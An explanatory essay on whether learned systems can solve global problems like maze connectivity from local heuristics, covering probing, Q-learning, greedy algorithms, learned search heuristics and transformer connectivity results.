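# Can learned systems solve global problems with local heuristics and no global model?

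## What are local rules, global problems and global models?

A program can judge whether a photograph contains grass from only a few patches, because a patch of thin green blades is good evidence wherever it appears. Whether a maze has a way out depends on how the corridors connect across the whole drawing, so no single patch can settle the question except in lucky cases, such as when it shows a bricked-up exit. If a maze has exactly one route from entrance to exit, drawing a short wall across that route changes the answer from yes to no, even though the rest of the drawing stays the same.

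The maze poses a global problem, meaning one whose answer depends on how distant parts of the input fit together. A local rule, or heuristic, is a simple computation that uses a small part of the input or situation and is often, though not always, right. For example, "thin green blades mean grass" is a local rule that fails on a shaggy green carpet. Machine-learning systems, which get their behaviour from examples instead of a programmer's instructions, constantly pick up such rules, and people tend to notice when one fails. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a system that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In their collection, photographs with a ruler in them were more likely to show a malignant lesion, so the system learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer.

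That rule is useless outside the collection it came from, but many local rules are valid within their scope. The open question is whether a trained system can solve global problems by combining many such rules, or must build an internal model of the whole.

### Four ways to combine local rules

The simplest way to combine local rules is to add their outputs. Each patch of the photograph raises or lowers a score for grass, and the total decides the answer. Researchers call a system a bag of heuristics when its answers come from summing the outputs of a very large set of local rules, with no single short algorithm behind them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes today's generative AI as scores of disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other. Prominent researchers dispute that description. Addition alone works better for detecting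 grass than for judging whether a maze can be solved, because two mazes can contain the same numbers of corners, corridors and dead ends even if only one has a way out.

Rules can also form layers, where later rules work on the results of earlier ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses image-recognition networks as the standard case. In these networks, early layers detect lines and edges, later layers combine them into patterns, and the last layers detect objects. A rule in a later layer may combine only a few numbers, but each of those numbers already represents a larger area of the image.

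Repetition over time is a different route to the same end. Put a pencil mark on the entrance of the maze, then mark every open square that touches a marked square, and go round again. No step involves more than a square and its neighbours, yet after enough rounds a mark reaches the exit if, and only if, a route exists. (The marks on the paper do add up to a record of the whole maze, which is an early warning that "no global model" needs a careful definition.)

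Finally, a system can write down intermediate results and read them back. Schoolchildren add long numbers this way, one column and one carry at a time. A language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, can similarly write out steps before its answer. These written steps are usually called a scratchpad or chain of thought.

### What "having a global model" can mean

The idea of an internal model is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting, as Quanta Magazine recounts. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the approach and declared that "the world is its own best model". The term "world model" has since spread to so many fields that it no longer has a single meaning. *Agentic World Modeling*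 (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of more than 400 works, notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its video frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task.

Distinguishing three terms clears up much of the confusion. A state representation is an internal encoding of the whole current situation, such as the position on a board. A transition model is an internal predictor of how the situation changes after each action. Planning means comparing possible courses of action before choosing one. "World model", or "global model", can mean either a state representation or a transition model, and a system may or may not use either one to plan.

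A chess player can have some of these without the others. Someone who has memorised an opening can recite ten correct moves without knowing where the pieces now stand, which requires no state representation, transition model or planning. A child who can rebuild the position from memory but never learned how the knight moves has a state representation but no working transition model. A strong player in a one-minute game knows the position and could say what any move would lead to, but often has no time to plan by comparing lines and plays the move that looks right. A correspondence player, who has days for each move, may plan by trying out continuations on a second board, so the player doesn't have to remember the position.

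Transition models also vary in power. Mitchell describes a scale, due to Jacob Andreas of MIT, that orders models by the questions they can help answer. A look-up table only returns stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. Predicting that requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier.

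None of these machines has to choose anything. Chu and colleagues give the example of a weather emulator, which can project the weather forward without a planner. They distinguish a predictor, which only has to get the next step right, from a simulator, whose steps remain usable when chained together, respond sensibly to a change of action and follow the laws of the domain. A one-step predictor is a sort of local rule, local in time rather than space, and its small errors can compound until a long chain of predictions is useless.

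We cannot tell which of these a system contains just from how it learned. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. A model-based system plans with a transition model, an identifiable part that the designers either supply (the rules of chess, for example) or train as a separate module. A model-free system learns which actions lead to more reward, without being given a transition model or trained to build one. It might still form something like a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites work by Erik Wijmans and colleagues, who reported evidence of internal "maps" in model-free navigation agents.

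### Looking inside a network

To find out whether such a map exists, we have to examine a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic. The input becomes a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function that acts roughly like a threshold. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. Training adjusts the weights until the final numbers come close to the desired answers. The numbers that the layers produce for a particular input are the network's internal activity, or activations.

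Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Two kinds of component add to the numbers in these lists. Attention copies information between tokens. It computes a query from the current token, compares the query with a key at each token it can draw on, and copies information in proportion to the match. In "A scared, winged creature", an example from Beckmann and Queloz, attention can copy information from "scared" and "winged" to "creature", which makes "fly" a likelier next word than "debate". The other component, a multi-layer perceptron, processes each token's list separately.

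Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, express the list at any depth as the starting list plus everything the components have added so far. So a transformer both adds votes and stacks layers, and when it produces text token by token, it can also repeat steps and use a scratchpad. Attention can join two distant tokens in a single step, so a rule in a transformer is local if it uses few tokens, and the distance between them hardly matters.

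To find out whether a network's activations carry a particular piece of information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation network carries information about the input's language, English or French. Researchers can't tell by looking at the activations, so they feed them to a probe, correct it whenever it names the wrong language, and track its error. If the information is missing, the error stays high. The usual probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks which side of a threshold the total falls on.

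A successful probe proves that information is available in a network, but the network may never use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training. Because the tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes still read verb tense from these networks' sentence encodings with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, depending on the design, where guessing gives 50 percent. Probes scored about the same on networks trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense.

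Much of this information seems to have come from the ready-made word encodings the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started networks from random encodings, probes for tense were only 60 to 63 percent accurate. The automatic sorting by tense agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89 percent of the time, so the data included some sentences that didn't belong. The networks were also of older designs than the transformer, so the figures may not carry over to current models. But information can still be present in a transformer without being used, since nothing about the design prevents this.

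An intervention is the way to close it: researchers delete or edit part of the internal activity and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. One version, amnesic probing, reuses the direction w that a linear probe has found. From the activations h it computes

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes whatever lies along w and leaves the rest alone. With only two activations, h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0) give (0, 4). If the network then does markedly worse at its task, the deleted information was probably doing some work. Activation patching swaps information instead of deleting it. Researchers take the part of the activity that the probe reads from an input with some property, insert it while the network processes an input without that property, and see whether the output shifts accordingly.

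Barez and colleagues warn that a network may hold the same information in a second place, so unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not prove that the network wasn't using the deleted information. They also warn that deletion can damage neighbouring information, so a drop in performance may not come from losing the targeted information.

### A definition with conditions

Li and colleagues build their definition of a world model out of these methods. They restrict it to state representations and leave the effects of actions to later work. Their set-up has a world W, an observation function α that turns the world into input data X, and a network f that turns X into an output Y. Cut the network at some layer and call the activity there Z, so that f₁ leads from X to Z and f₂ from Z to Y. The activity contains a world model M if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the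 activity to M, such that

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In words, simplifying the world directly gives the same result as observing it, running the first part of the network on the observation, and then using g to read off M. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is a real living room, α is the camera, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. In effect, g is a probe. Both g and φ have to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance, because with a complicated enough g almost anything would count as a model.

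Trivial cases still get through, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function can compute it from the input. Even plain statistics about which words occur together contain a rough picture of geography, so a map of the world inside a language model may not count as learned. The model is "emergent" only if no simple function can compute it from the output either. A network whose task is to report the sentiment of a text will represent sentiment internally, so that representation is not emergent.

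The last condition is that the model be "causal", so that at least some aspect of the output depends on it. The classic example comes from Alec Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activity tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When they held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, positive ones. The neuron does not determine the next character, so it is only a partial model of what the network does. Li and colleagues also allow for a "local world model", which operates only on some kinds of input, and they speculate that general-purpose systems may offer nothing better. ("Local" here concerns where a model applies and has nothing to do with local rules.)

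A system can give perfect answers without having a model in this sense. A table of tic-tac-toe move sequences and the resulting boards, for example, would make flawless predictions but contain no model. Real networks fit the equation only approximately, so a network with a world model may also use miscellaneous heuristics. Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks mix the two, and cite one that learned from Othello moves. Evidence of local rules in a network is therefore only weak evidence against a world model, and vice versa.

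### The question in testable form

Experiments therefore need more specific questions than "Does it have a global model?" One is what the network computes on the way to its answer, tested with interventions as well as probes. Another is whether the method still works when the maze is larger than any in training, or when the input is out of distribution (unlike the training examples) in some other way. Li and colleagues suspect that arguments over world models are often really about this.

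Barez and colleagues argue that how a system solves a problem matters for safety in certain cases. Tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and a guarantee that must hold beyond the tested inputs requires some knowledge of the mechanism. They acknowledge that such analysis takes substantial resources, is often incomplete, and does not guarantee control. Suppose a system solves every maze up to twenty squares wide. It may be spreading marks outward from the entrance or adding up votes from the shapes of corners, and we can't tell which from its perfect record on small mazes.

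## When do local steps provably add up to a global solution?

The pencil marks in the maze show only whether there is a way out. With numbers in place of marks, the same procedure also finds the shortest route. For example, in a corridor of five cells, A to E, with the exit at E, the exit starts at 0 and the other cells start at ∞, meaning "no route known yet". The procedure then sweeps the corridor repeatedly, each time replacing the number in every cell except the exit with one plus the smallest number among its neighbours, using the numbers from the previous sweep.

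| | A | B | C | D | E (exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep 2 | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep 3 | ∞ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sweep 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A fifth sweep changes none of the numbers. Someone at A can now reach the exit by always stepping to the neighbouring cell with the smallest number, without looking more than one cell ahead.

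This provably works in any maze. Suppose that after k sweeps every cell within k steps of the exit has its correct distance and every other cell still has ∞. A cell k + 1 steps away then has a neighbour with the number k and none with a smaller one, so the next sweep gives it k + 1. The supposition is true when k is 0, so it stays true after every sweep.

Information moves one cell per sweep, which is why A has no number until the fourth. The number of sweeps therefore depends on how many steps the farthest cell is from the exit, which can grow much faster than the width of the maze. In a maze twenty squares wide and twenty high, a single corridor that winds back and forth can be about two hundred squares long. We could finish the corridor from A to E in one sweep by working from E back to A and using each new number at once, but to pick that order we would already have to know which way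 the exit lies.

Starting from old numbers can also fail. If the passage between C and D is blocked after the fourth sweep and the sweeps continue, the numbers in A, B and C go from 4, 3, 2 to 4, 3, 4, then 4, 5, 4, then 6, 5, 6. Each of the three cells takes its number from another of the three, so the numbers rise forever and never settle on "no route".

The same speed limit applies to some neural networks. In a convolution layer, the usual building block for images, each square's new numbers depend only on that square and its immediate neighbours. In *Heuristic Search Planning with Deep Neural Networks*, Chrestien, Pevný and colleagues (2021) criticised an earlier network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban for this limit. Each of its outputs came after fourteen convolution layers, so information could travel at most fourteen squares. They added attention, which relates any two squares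 in a single layer, and an encoding of position, because attention alone has no measure of distance.

### Learning the numbers by walking

The finished numbers in the corridor satisfy a condition that the mathematician Richard Bellman formulated in the 1950s for a much wider class of problems:

V*(x) = maxₐ [ R(x, a) + γ Σᵧ P(y | x, a) V*(y) ].

The value V* of a state x is the immediate reward R(x, a) of the best action a, plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An action may lead to any of several states y, so the equation weights the value of each by its probability P. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor, every step has a reward of −1, nothing happens by chance, and γ can be 1. V* is then minus the distance to the exit, and the equation reduces to "one plus the smallest number among the neighbours".

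Anyone who wants to compute V* directly from this equation needs P, which is a transition model. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, does without one. It keeps a table with an entry Q(x, a) for every action in every state, an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in x and acting optimally afterwards. After each real step, from x by action a to y with reward r, it changes a single entry:

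Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(y, b) ].

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate in square brackets. Suppose stepping into the exit gives a reward of 1, other steps give none, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and all entries start at zero. The first walk from A to E changes only the entry for moving right from D, which becomes 0.5. The second walk raises that entry to 0.75 and the entry for moving right from C to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The entry for moving right from A stays at zero until the fourth walk.

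P does not appear in the update because the update uses experience instead. If an action leads to y three times out of four, then in the long run three quarters of its updates use y. Choosing an action doesn't require a model either. With V* alone, a walker would have to know where each action leads to compare them, but the Q-table has a value for each action. Watkins and Dayan (1992) write in *Q-Learning* that agents can learn to act optimally "without requiring them to build maps of the domains".

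Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, so that the updates can overcome any bad start, while their squares add up to a finite number, so that chance fluctuations die away. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on will do.
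- The discount is below 1, or else the world has goal states that are bound to end every run sooner or later.
- Every pair of state and action has its own entry in a look-up table.

The first condition requires the learner to receive the whole current state, which in a maze means knowing which square it is on. The theorem would not cover a robot that detects only the walls around it, because the robot would treat many different corners as the same state. Q-learning needs no transition model, but somebody has to supply the state representation. Because of the second condition, the theorem guarantees nothing after any finite amount of experience.

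The proof also connects learning without a model to learning with one. Watkins and Dayan imagine every step of experience written on a card, and a game in which the player draws a card that matches the current state and action, collects the reward written on it and moves to the next state listed there. At any moment, the Q-table contains exactly the best achievable scores in this game. As the deck grows, the game increasingly resembles the real world. They add that a learner that stores its experiences and replays them endlessly computes the best actions for the world as represented in its sample, which is what a model-based method does. They describe model-free and model-based learning as ends of a continuum.

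### What the finished table contains

Each number in the finished table depends on the whole maze, since closing one passage can change entries a hundred squares away. In that sense the table is a global summary, and the local rule "take the step with the best number" works only because of it. But the table is not a transition model, because it doesn't record where a step leads.

The summary also works for only one goal. If the exit moves from E to A, the old table sends a walker the wrong way from every cell. Somebody with a floor plan could redo the sweeps on paper, but a Q-learner has to walk the corridor again until rewards from the new exit have spread back through the table.

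A separate table for each possible goal would avoid this, but a maze of 400 squares would then need 160,000 distances. The tables would also contain a map of the maze, because any two squares at distance 1 are neighbours. The update rule itself does not compare future courses of action, although researchers have found planning inside some networks that learned without a model.

### When the obvious next step is safe

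Tables are useful because the step that looks best at the moment is not always right. A greedy procedure takes that step and never reconsiders. Suppose a shopkeeper has coins of 1, 3 and 4 and must pay out 6 in as few coins as possible. The greedy method takes the largest coin that fits, a 4, and then needs two 1s, so it uses three coins when two 3s would be enough.

This is another shortest-path problem, with the amount still owed as the cell and each coin as a step. Write f(n) for the fewest coins that make n. Then

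f(6) = 1 + min( f(5), f(3), f(2) ) = 1 + min( 2, 1, 2 ) = 2.

Once the values of f are known, always choosing the coin that leaves the smallest f gives an optimal solution. The greedy shopkeeper fails because ranking coins by size ignores how the remaining amount will break into coins.

For some problems, choosing items in order of weight is enough. Suppose we want a set of items with the greatest total weight, and a rule determines which sets are allowed. The allowed sets form a matroid if they include the empty set and every subset of an allowed set, and if they meet the exchange condition: whenever one allowed set has fewer items than another, we can add some item of the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set. A classic theorem, usually credited to Richard Rado and Jack Edmonds, shows that for a matroid, the greedy method of repeatedly adding the heaviest item that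 keeps the set allowed finds the best set for every choice of non-negative weights. Conversely, if removing items never makes a set forbidden but the exchange condition fails, the greedy method fails to find the best set for some choice of weights.

Linking villages with the cheapest set of cables is the standard example. The greedy method goes through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and lays each one unless it would close a loop. The sets of cables without loops form a matroid, so the method never has to undo a choice. If a minimum-cost network lacks the cheapest cable, adding it creates a loop, and removing any other cable from that loop leaves a network that still connects every village and costs no more.

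But the greedy method can fail when booking a lecture hall. A long lecture worth 3 might overlap with two short ones worth 2 each that don't overlap with each other. The greedy method books the long one, for a total value of 3, when the two short ones would give 4. The exchange condition fails because the set with only the long lecture is smaller than the set with the two short ones, yet neither short lecture can be added to it.

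The greedy method for laying cables doesn't look ahead, but it still requires some global knowledge. To tell whether a cable would close a loop, we have to solve a small maze problem at each step by finding out whether the two villages are already connected, perhaps through a dozen others.

### What is lost when a network replaces the table

Tables are impractical for large problems. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, too many for any learner to visit each one even once. The usual remedy is function approximation, in which a network or a simpler formula with adjustable weights estimates the values, so that experience in one state carries over to similar states. The convergence proof for tables does not cover these estimates. Baird (1995) showed in *Residual Algorithms* that methods guaranteed to converge with look-up tables can easily become unstable with function approximation,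 even when the estimate is just a weighted sum.

The trouble arises because updates carry over from one state to others. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that updating one state's estimate in a table leaves the others unchanged, while updating shared weights also changes the estimates for similar states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example that can be worked by hand. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, every reward is zero and the discount is 0.99, so both true values are zero.

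Suppose the estimates share one weight, w, and equal w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. They can represent the correct answer, which is w = 0. If training starts at w = 1 and uses only steps from state 1, the estimate there is 1 and the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update raises w. That also raises the estimate for state 2, and with it the next target. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after a hundred updates w has passed 10,000. A learner that trained on the states as it visited them would spend nearly all its time in state 2, where each update multiplies w by 0.996 and the error slowly disappears.

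In Baird's star-shaped counterexample, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, five outer states all lead to one inner state. Training samples the six states equally often, and the weights grow without bound. The survey attributes this to the combination of three ingredients, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad: function approximation, updating estimates from other estimates, and off-policy learning, in which the training data come from behaviour other than the behaviour being evaluated. The survey's claim that any two are safe together is too strong, since *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case of divergence in on-policy learning as well.

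Researchers have found partial repairs. Baird proposed a variant with guaranteed convergence but found that it may learn very slowly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon proved that the weights in two popular methods may oscillate but cannot leave a bounded region. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version of Q-learning for estimates that are weighted sums, though the answer is only as accurate as such sums allow.

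The deep Q-network, Google DeepMind's program for Atari games, uses all three ingredients, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and it is one of the most successful practical methods in the field. Such systems may well find good solutions, but the 1992 theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Learned estimates inside an explicit search

One way to keep some guarantee is to let a network do only part of the work. A*, the standard algorithm for finding routes, keeps a list of the places it has reached. For each place, it adds the distance travelled so far, g, to an estimate of the distance remaining, h, which is called the heuristic. It then expands the place with the smallest total, adding that place's neighbours to the list. If h never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* returns a shortest route. Straight-line distance meets this condition but ignores walls, so the search spends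 much of its time exploring dead ends.

*Learning Local Heuristics for Search-Based Navigation Planning* (2023) introduced LoHA*, in which a network corrects the straight-line estimate of the distance to the goal using only a small window of the map. The network predicts the extra distance needed to get out of the window. Suppose the straight-line estimate is 10, but a wall stands in the way. The best exit from the window is a distance of 7 away along the shortest path, and the straight-line estimate from there is 8. The better estimate is then 15, so the network should output 5.

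An explicit search then joins the pieces. It expands the place that the learned correction ranks best among those whose total is within a chosen factor of the smallest. The route is therefore no worse than that factor times the optimum, even if the network is badly wrong. LoHA* expanded between 2 and 20 times fewer places than the same search without the network.

The same group at Carnegie Mellon University later reduced the searching needed to produce training data. In *A Data Efficient Framework for Learning Local Heuristics*, Veerapaneni, Park and colleagues (2024) noticed that an ordinary search across the whole map solves many window problems along the way. All routes that continue from a given place share the same path up to that place, so the long search ranks the continuations just as a separate local search would. For windows reaching four cells in each direction, separate searches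 needed about 74 expansions per training example, compared with 5 when the examples came from long searches, including unfinished ones.

They tested a simulated car, described by its position, heading and speed, on ten maps of 1,024 by 1,024 cells with obstacles covering 30 percent of the area. The trained network cut expansions by a factor of up to 3.9, but it was so slow to run that each problem took about 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.1 for the baseline.

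Many other learned estimates lack the safety factor. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, note that these estimates typically overestimate in places and so lose the guarantee of a shortest route. They also prove that if A\* may revisit places when it finds a shorter way to them, its route exceeds the shortest length by at most the largest overestimate along a shortest route. With a training method that penalises overestimates, about one estimate in a million was too high on simplified versions of the Rubik's Cube.

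Networks that process the whole map at once have had a mixed record. *TransPath* (Kirilenko et al., 2023) reported up to four times less search effort than A*, with routes on average less than 0.3 percent longer than the shortest. *UPath* (Ananikian, Drozdov and Yakovlev, 2026) retested that network on 20,000 problems from ten kinds of map, including city streets, floor plans and mazes. In that test, the network expanded 11 percent more cells than plain A*, and its routes were 26 percent longer than the shortest.

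Their own network, trained only on random noise and simple shapes, expanded 53 percent fewer cells than A* on the same problems, with routes 1.1 percent longer than the optimum. On maps twice as wide and twice as high, it still halved the number of cells expanded, but it found a shortest route in only 24 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for a version trained at that size. Ananikian and colleagues did not include LoHA* in the comparison, so it is still unclear whether small windows or more varied training maps help more on unfamiliar maps.

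A network can also handle the global part of the problem and leave the local part to search. In *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026), a network computes a score for every point of the map at once, and a local search looks a few steps ahead for the route that ends at the best score. A search that only climbs towards higher scores can get stuck where the network's output is uneven, but looking further ahead gets it past such spots without retraining the network.

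## Which problems cannot be learned from local evidence?

Sweeping through the maze works because the procedure repeats its local rule until the information has crossed the whole drawing. A machine that combines local evidence in a single pass cannot tell whether a figure is connected, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their machine can have any number of detectors, and each can apply any rule to its own small window of the picture. The machine outputs "connected" if the weighted sum of the detectors' outputs passes a threshold.

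Four drawings are enough to make it fail. Each has three long horizontal bars, one above the other, with a short link at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is disconnected, and if both go down, the top bar is. The drawing is in one piece only when one link goes up and the other goes down.

With both links up, the drawing is disconnected, so the total must be below the threshold for the machine to classify it correctly. Turning down either link alone connects the drawing, so either change must raise the total past the threshold. Because the bars are longer than any window, no detector covers both ends, and each change adds the same amount whatever the other end looks like. Turning both links down therefore raises the total twice, and the machine classifies the drawing as connected when it is in two pieces.

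Minsky and Papert also proved that detectors cannot solve the connectivity problem if each one looks at a fixed number of points from anywhere in the picture, because the number they need grows with the picture. This version is closer to transformers, where the distance between tokens hardly matters. Lotfi, Fini and colleagues (2024) write in *Chain-of-Sketch* that the connectivity problem played a significant role in the "AI winter", when interest in the field collapsed. But the proofs cover a single round of voting, and modern networks have many layers.

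### One ring or two

A transformer can usually tell whether two points in a random graph are connected without having learned to follow the arrows between them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, drew 24 arrows at random between 24 points and trained a small transformer to say whether a path of arrows leads from one given point to another. It got about 80 percent right. In almost every case where it answered "not connected", either no arrow left the first point or no arrow reached the second. A local rule that checks only for these two conditions scores about 82 percent. On graphs made of separate rings, where every point has an arrow in and an arrow out, the transformer was right half the time, no better than guessing, even when the two points were only two steps apart.

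So Abbe and colleagues designed the cycle task, which has no such shortcut. The network receives a list of edges and two points, and has to predict whether a path connects the points. In half of the examples, the edges form one ring of 2n points, and the two points are on opposite sides of it. In the other half, the edges form two rings of n points each, and the two points are in different rings.

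For n = 3, the graph is either a hexagon or two triangles. Both have six points and six edges, with two edges at every point, so counting them doesn't tell the graphs apart. Looking at two edges doesn't help either. Of the 15 possible pairs of edges in the hexagon, 6 share a point and 9 don't. The two triangles give the same totals, because each triangle has three pairs that share a point. Knowing which two points the question is about doesn't change this. In both graphs, two touching edges form a chain of three points that contains exactly one of the queried points, and that point is at an end of the chain in four of the six cases. Since the points are named at random, seeing two edges gives no evidence about which graph it is.

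Three edges can be enough to distinguish two separate triangles from a hexagon. Two of the 20 ways to choose three edges from the triangles form a closed triangle, which the hexagon does not contain. Six of the 20 ways to choose three edges from the hexagon form an unbroken chain of four points, which the two triangles do not contain.

### The globality degree

The same holds for larger rings: any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases. A token belongs to at most one edge, so fewer than n tokens reveal nothing about the answer. Abbe and colleagues turn this into a general measure. For a task D with an input X of N tokens and an answer Y, the globality degree glob(D) is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

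I( X[S], P̂ ; Y ) = N^(−O(1)).

Here X[S] is the tokens at those positions, and P̂ is the histogram, which lists how often each token occurs in the whole input. I is the mutual information, which is zero if knowing the tokens and the histogram doesn't change the probability of any answer. The right-hand side means that the information may shrink as the input grows, but no faster than some fixed power of N, such as 1/N². For the cycle task, the globality degree is at least n, so it grows as the rings get larger.

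The definition includes the histogram because a transformer can easily average over all its tokens, ignoring their order. For example, whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of 1s depends on every bit, but the total count of 1s determines the answer, so the globality degree is low. If the question is only about the first half of the string, the total count doesn't help, and the globality degree is N/2 because a single unseen bit can flip the answer.

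A low globality degree means that a few tokens let a learner do slightly better than chance, which gives training something to build on. The answer may still depend on many tokens.

To test the idea, Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters (adjustable weights), using 512 new examples per training step. At all three sizes, the number of steps needed to reach 95 percent accuracy rose roughly exponentially with n. From n = 7 (only 14 points) upward, the smallest model still failed after 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples.

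However, the network began to learn n = 7 within the first 30,000 steps when its training examples were an even mixture of all sizes from 2 to 7. A few tokens are enough to answer some of the smaller examples, so the mixture has a lower globality degree than the largest size alone. The barrier therefore depends on the training examples as well as the problem.

### A theorem and a wider conjecture

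Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They exclude some special inputs, such as ones so frequent that memorising them would be enough. They have proved only that high globality prevents learning, and only for a variant of the cycle task.

In the variant, three strands run side by side through n stages and may swap places between stages. Their ends then join to their beginnings, forming one ring of 3n points with probability 2/3 and three rings of n points otherwise. The theorem applies to transformers of any polynomial size (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of n) in which every token can attend to every other and the weights and position codes start at random. It also assumes limited numerical precision or some added noise. Under these conditions,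 gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights step by step, cannot make the network score noticeably better than a constant answer in a polynomial number of steps.

The proof relies on the order of the swaps. Because the position codes are random, nothing in the untrained network marks which stage comes first, so the task would be just as hard to learn with the stages in any other order. But the answers for different orders are almost uncorrelated, so no adjustment of the weights can help with many orders at once. For a typical order, the training signal differs from the signal random labels would give by an amount that shrinks exponentially with n.

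The models in the experiment used causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones, so the theorem does not cover them. The experiment is still evidence for the conjecture. Abbe and colleagues expect that causal attention could make some tasks of higher globality learnable.

Parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even, has a low globality degree when the count covers the whole string, and Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformer with the right set-up could learn it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that small transformers could not fit even their training examples of parity, which the researchers attribute to the training process. This casts some doubt on the conjecture's prediction that tasks with a low globality degree can be learned. A different set-up might still succeed, but the globality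 degree probably misses some of what makes a task hard to learn.

### Solutions that training misses

The theorem also applies to networks with more than enough layers to trace the rings step by step. Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them.

A separate theory covers what a network could represent. Researchers have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, each of which may take a weighted vote of its inputs. If a widely believed conjecture is true, following a long chain of links is not in this class, so no fixed number of layers is enough for chains of every length.

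William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2025, however, that the number of layers needs to grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of points. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity on every graph in which no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart. If its weights are non-negative, it must fail on some graph where two connected points are 3^L + 1 steps apart.

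The factor of three comes from how attention combines information. Suppose every point has a list of the points within r steps of it. In one layer, each point compares its list with all the others and copies every list that overlaps with its own. Overlapping lists belong to points up to 2r steps apart, and each copied list reaches r steps further, so the new list reaches 3r. Starting from one step, five layers reach 243 steps, enough for the 200-square corridor, which would take the maze procedure about 200 sweeps.

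Ye and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but got almost none right when the graph was two separate chains of ten points. The ends of such a chain are nine steps apart, which is exactly the reach of two layers in the simplified model.

Ye and colleagues' analysis of the simplified model explains the failure. The model's weights divide into a part that extends paths and a part that scores points by their number of edges. Training on connected pairs within reach strengthens the part that extends paths. When a connected pair is out of reach, the model cannot trace the path, so it can improve only by predicting that two points with many edges are connected. If the training data contains too many of these pairs, the model comes to rely on edge counts instead of paths. When the researchers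 removed the graphs that were too wide, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned to follow paths.

Altabaa and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained transformers. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy. An "easy" prediction usually rests on weights that a theorist worked out by hand, which training is not guaranteed to find.

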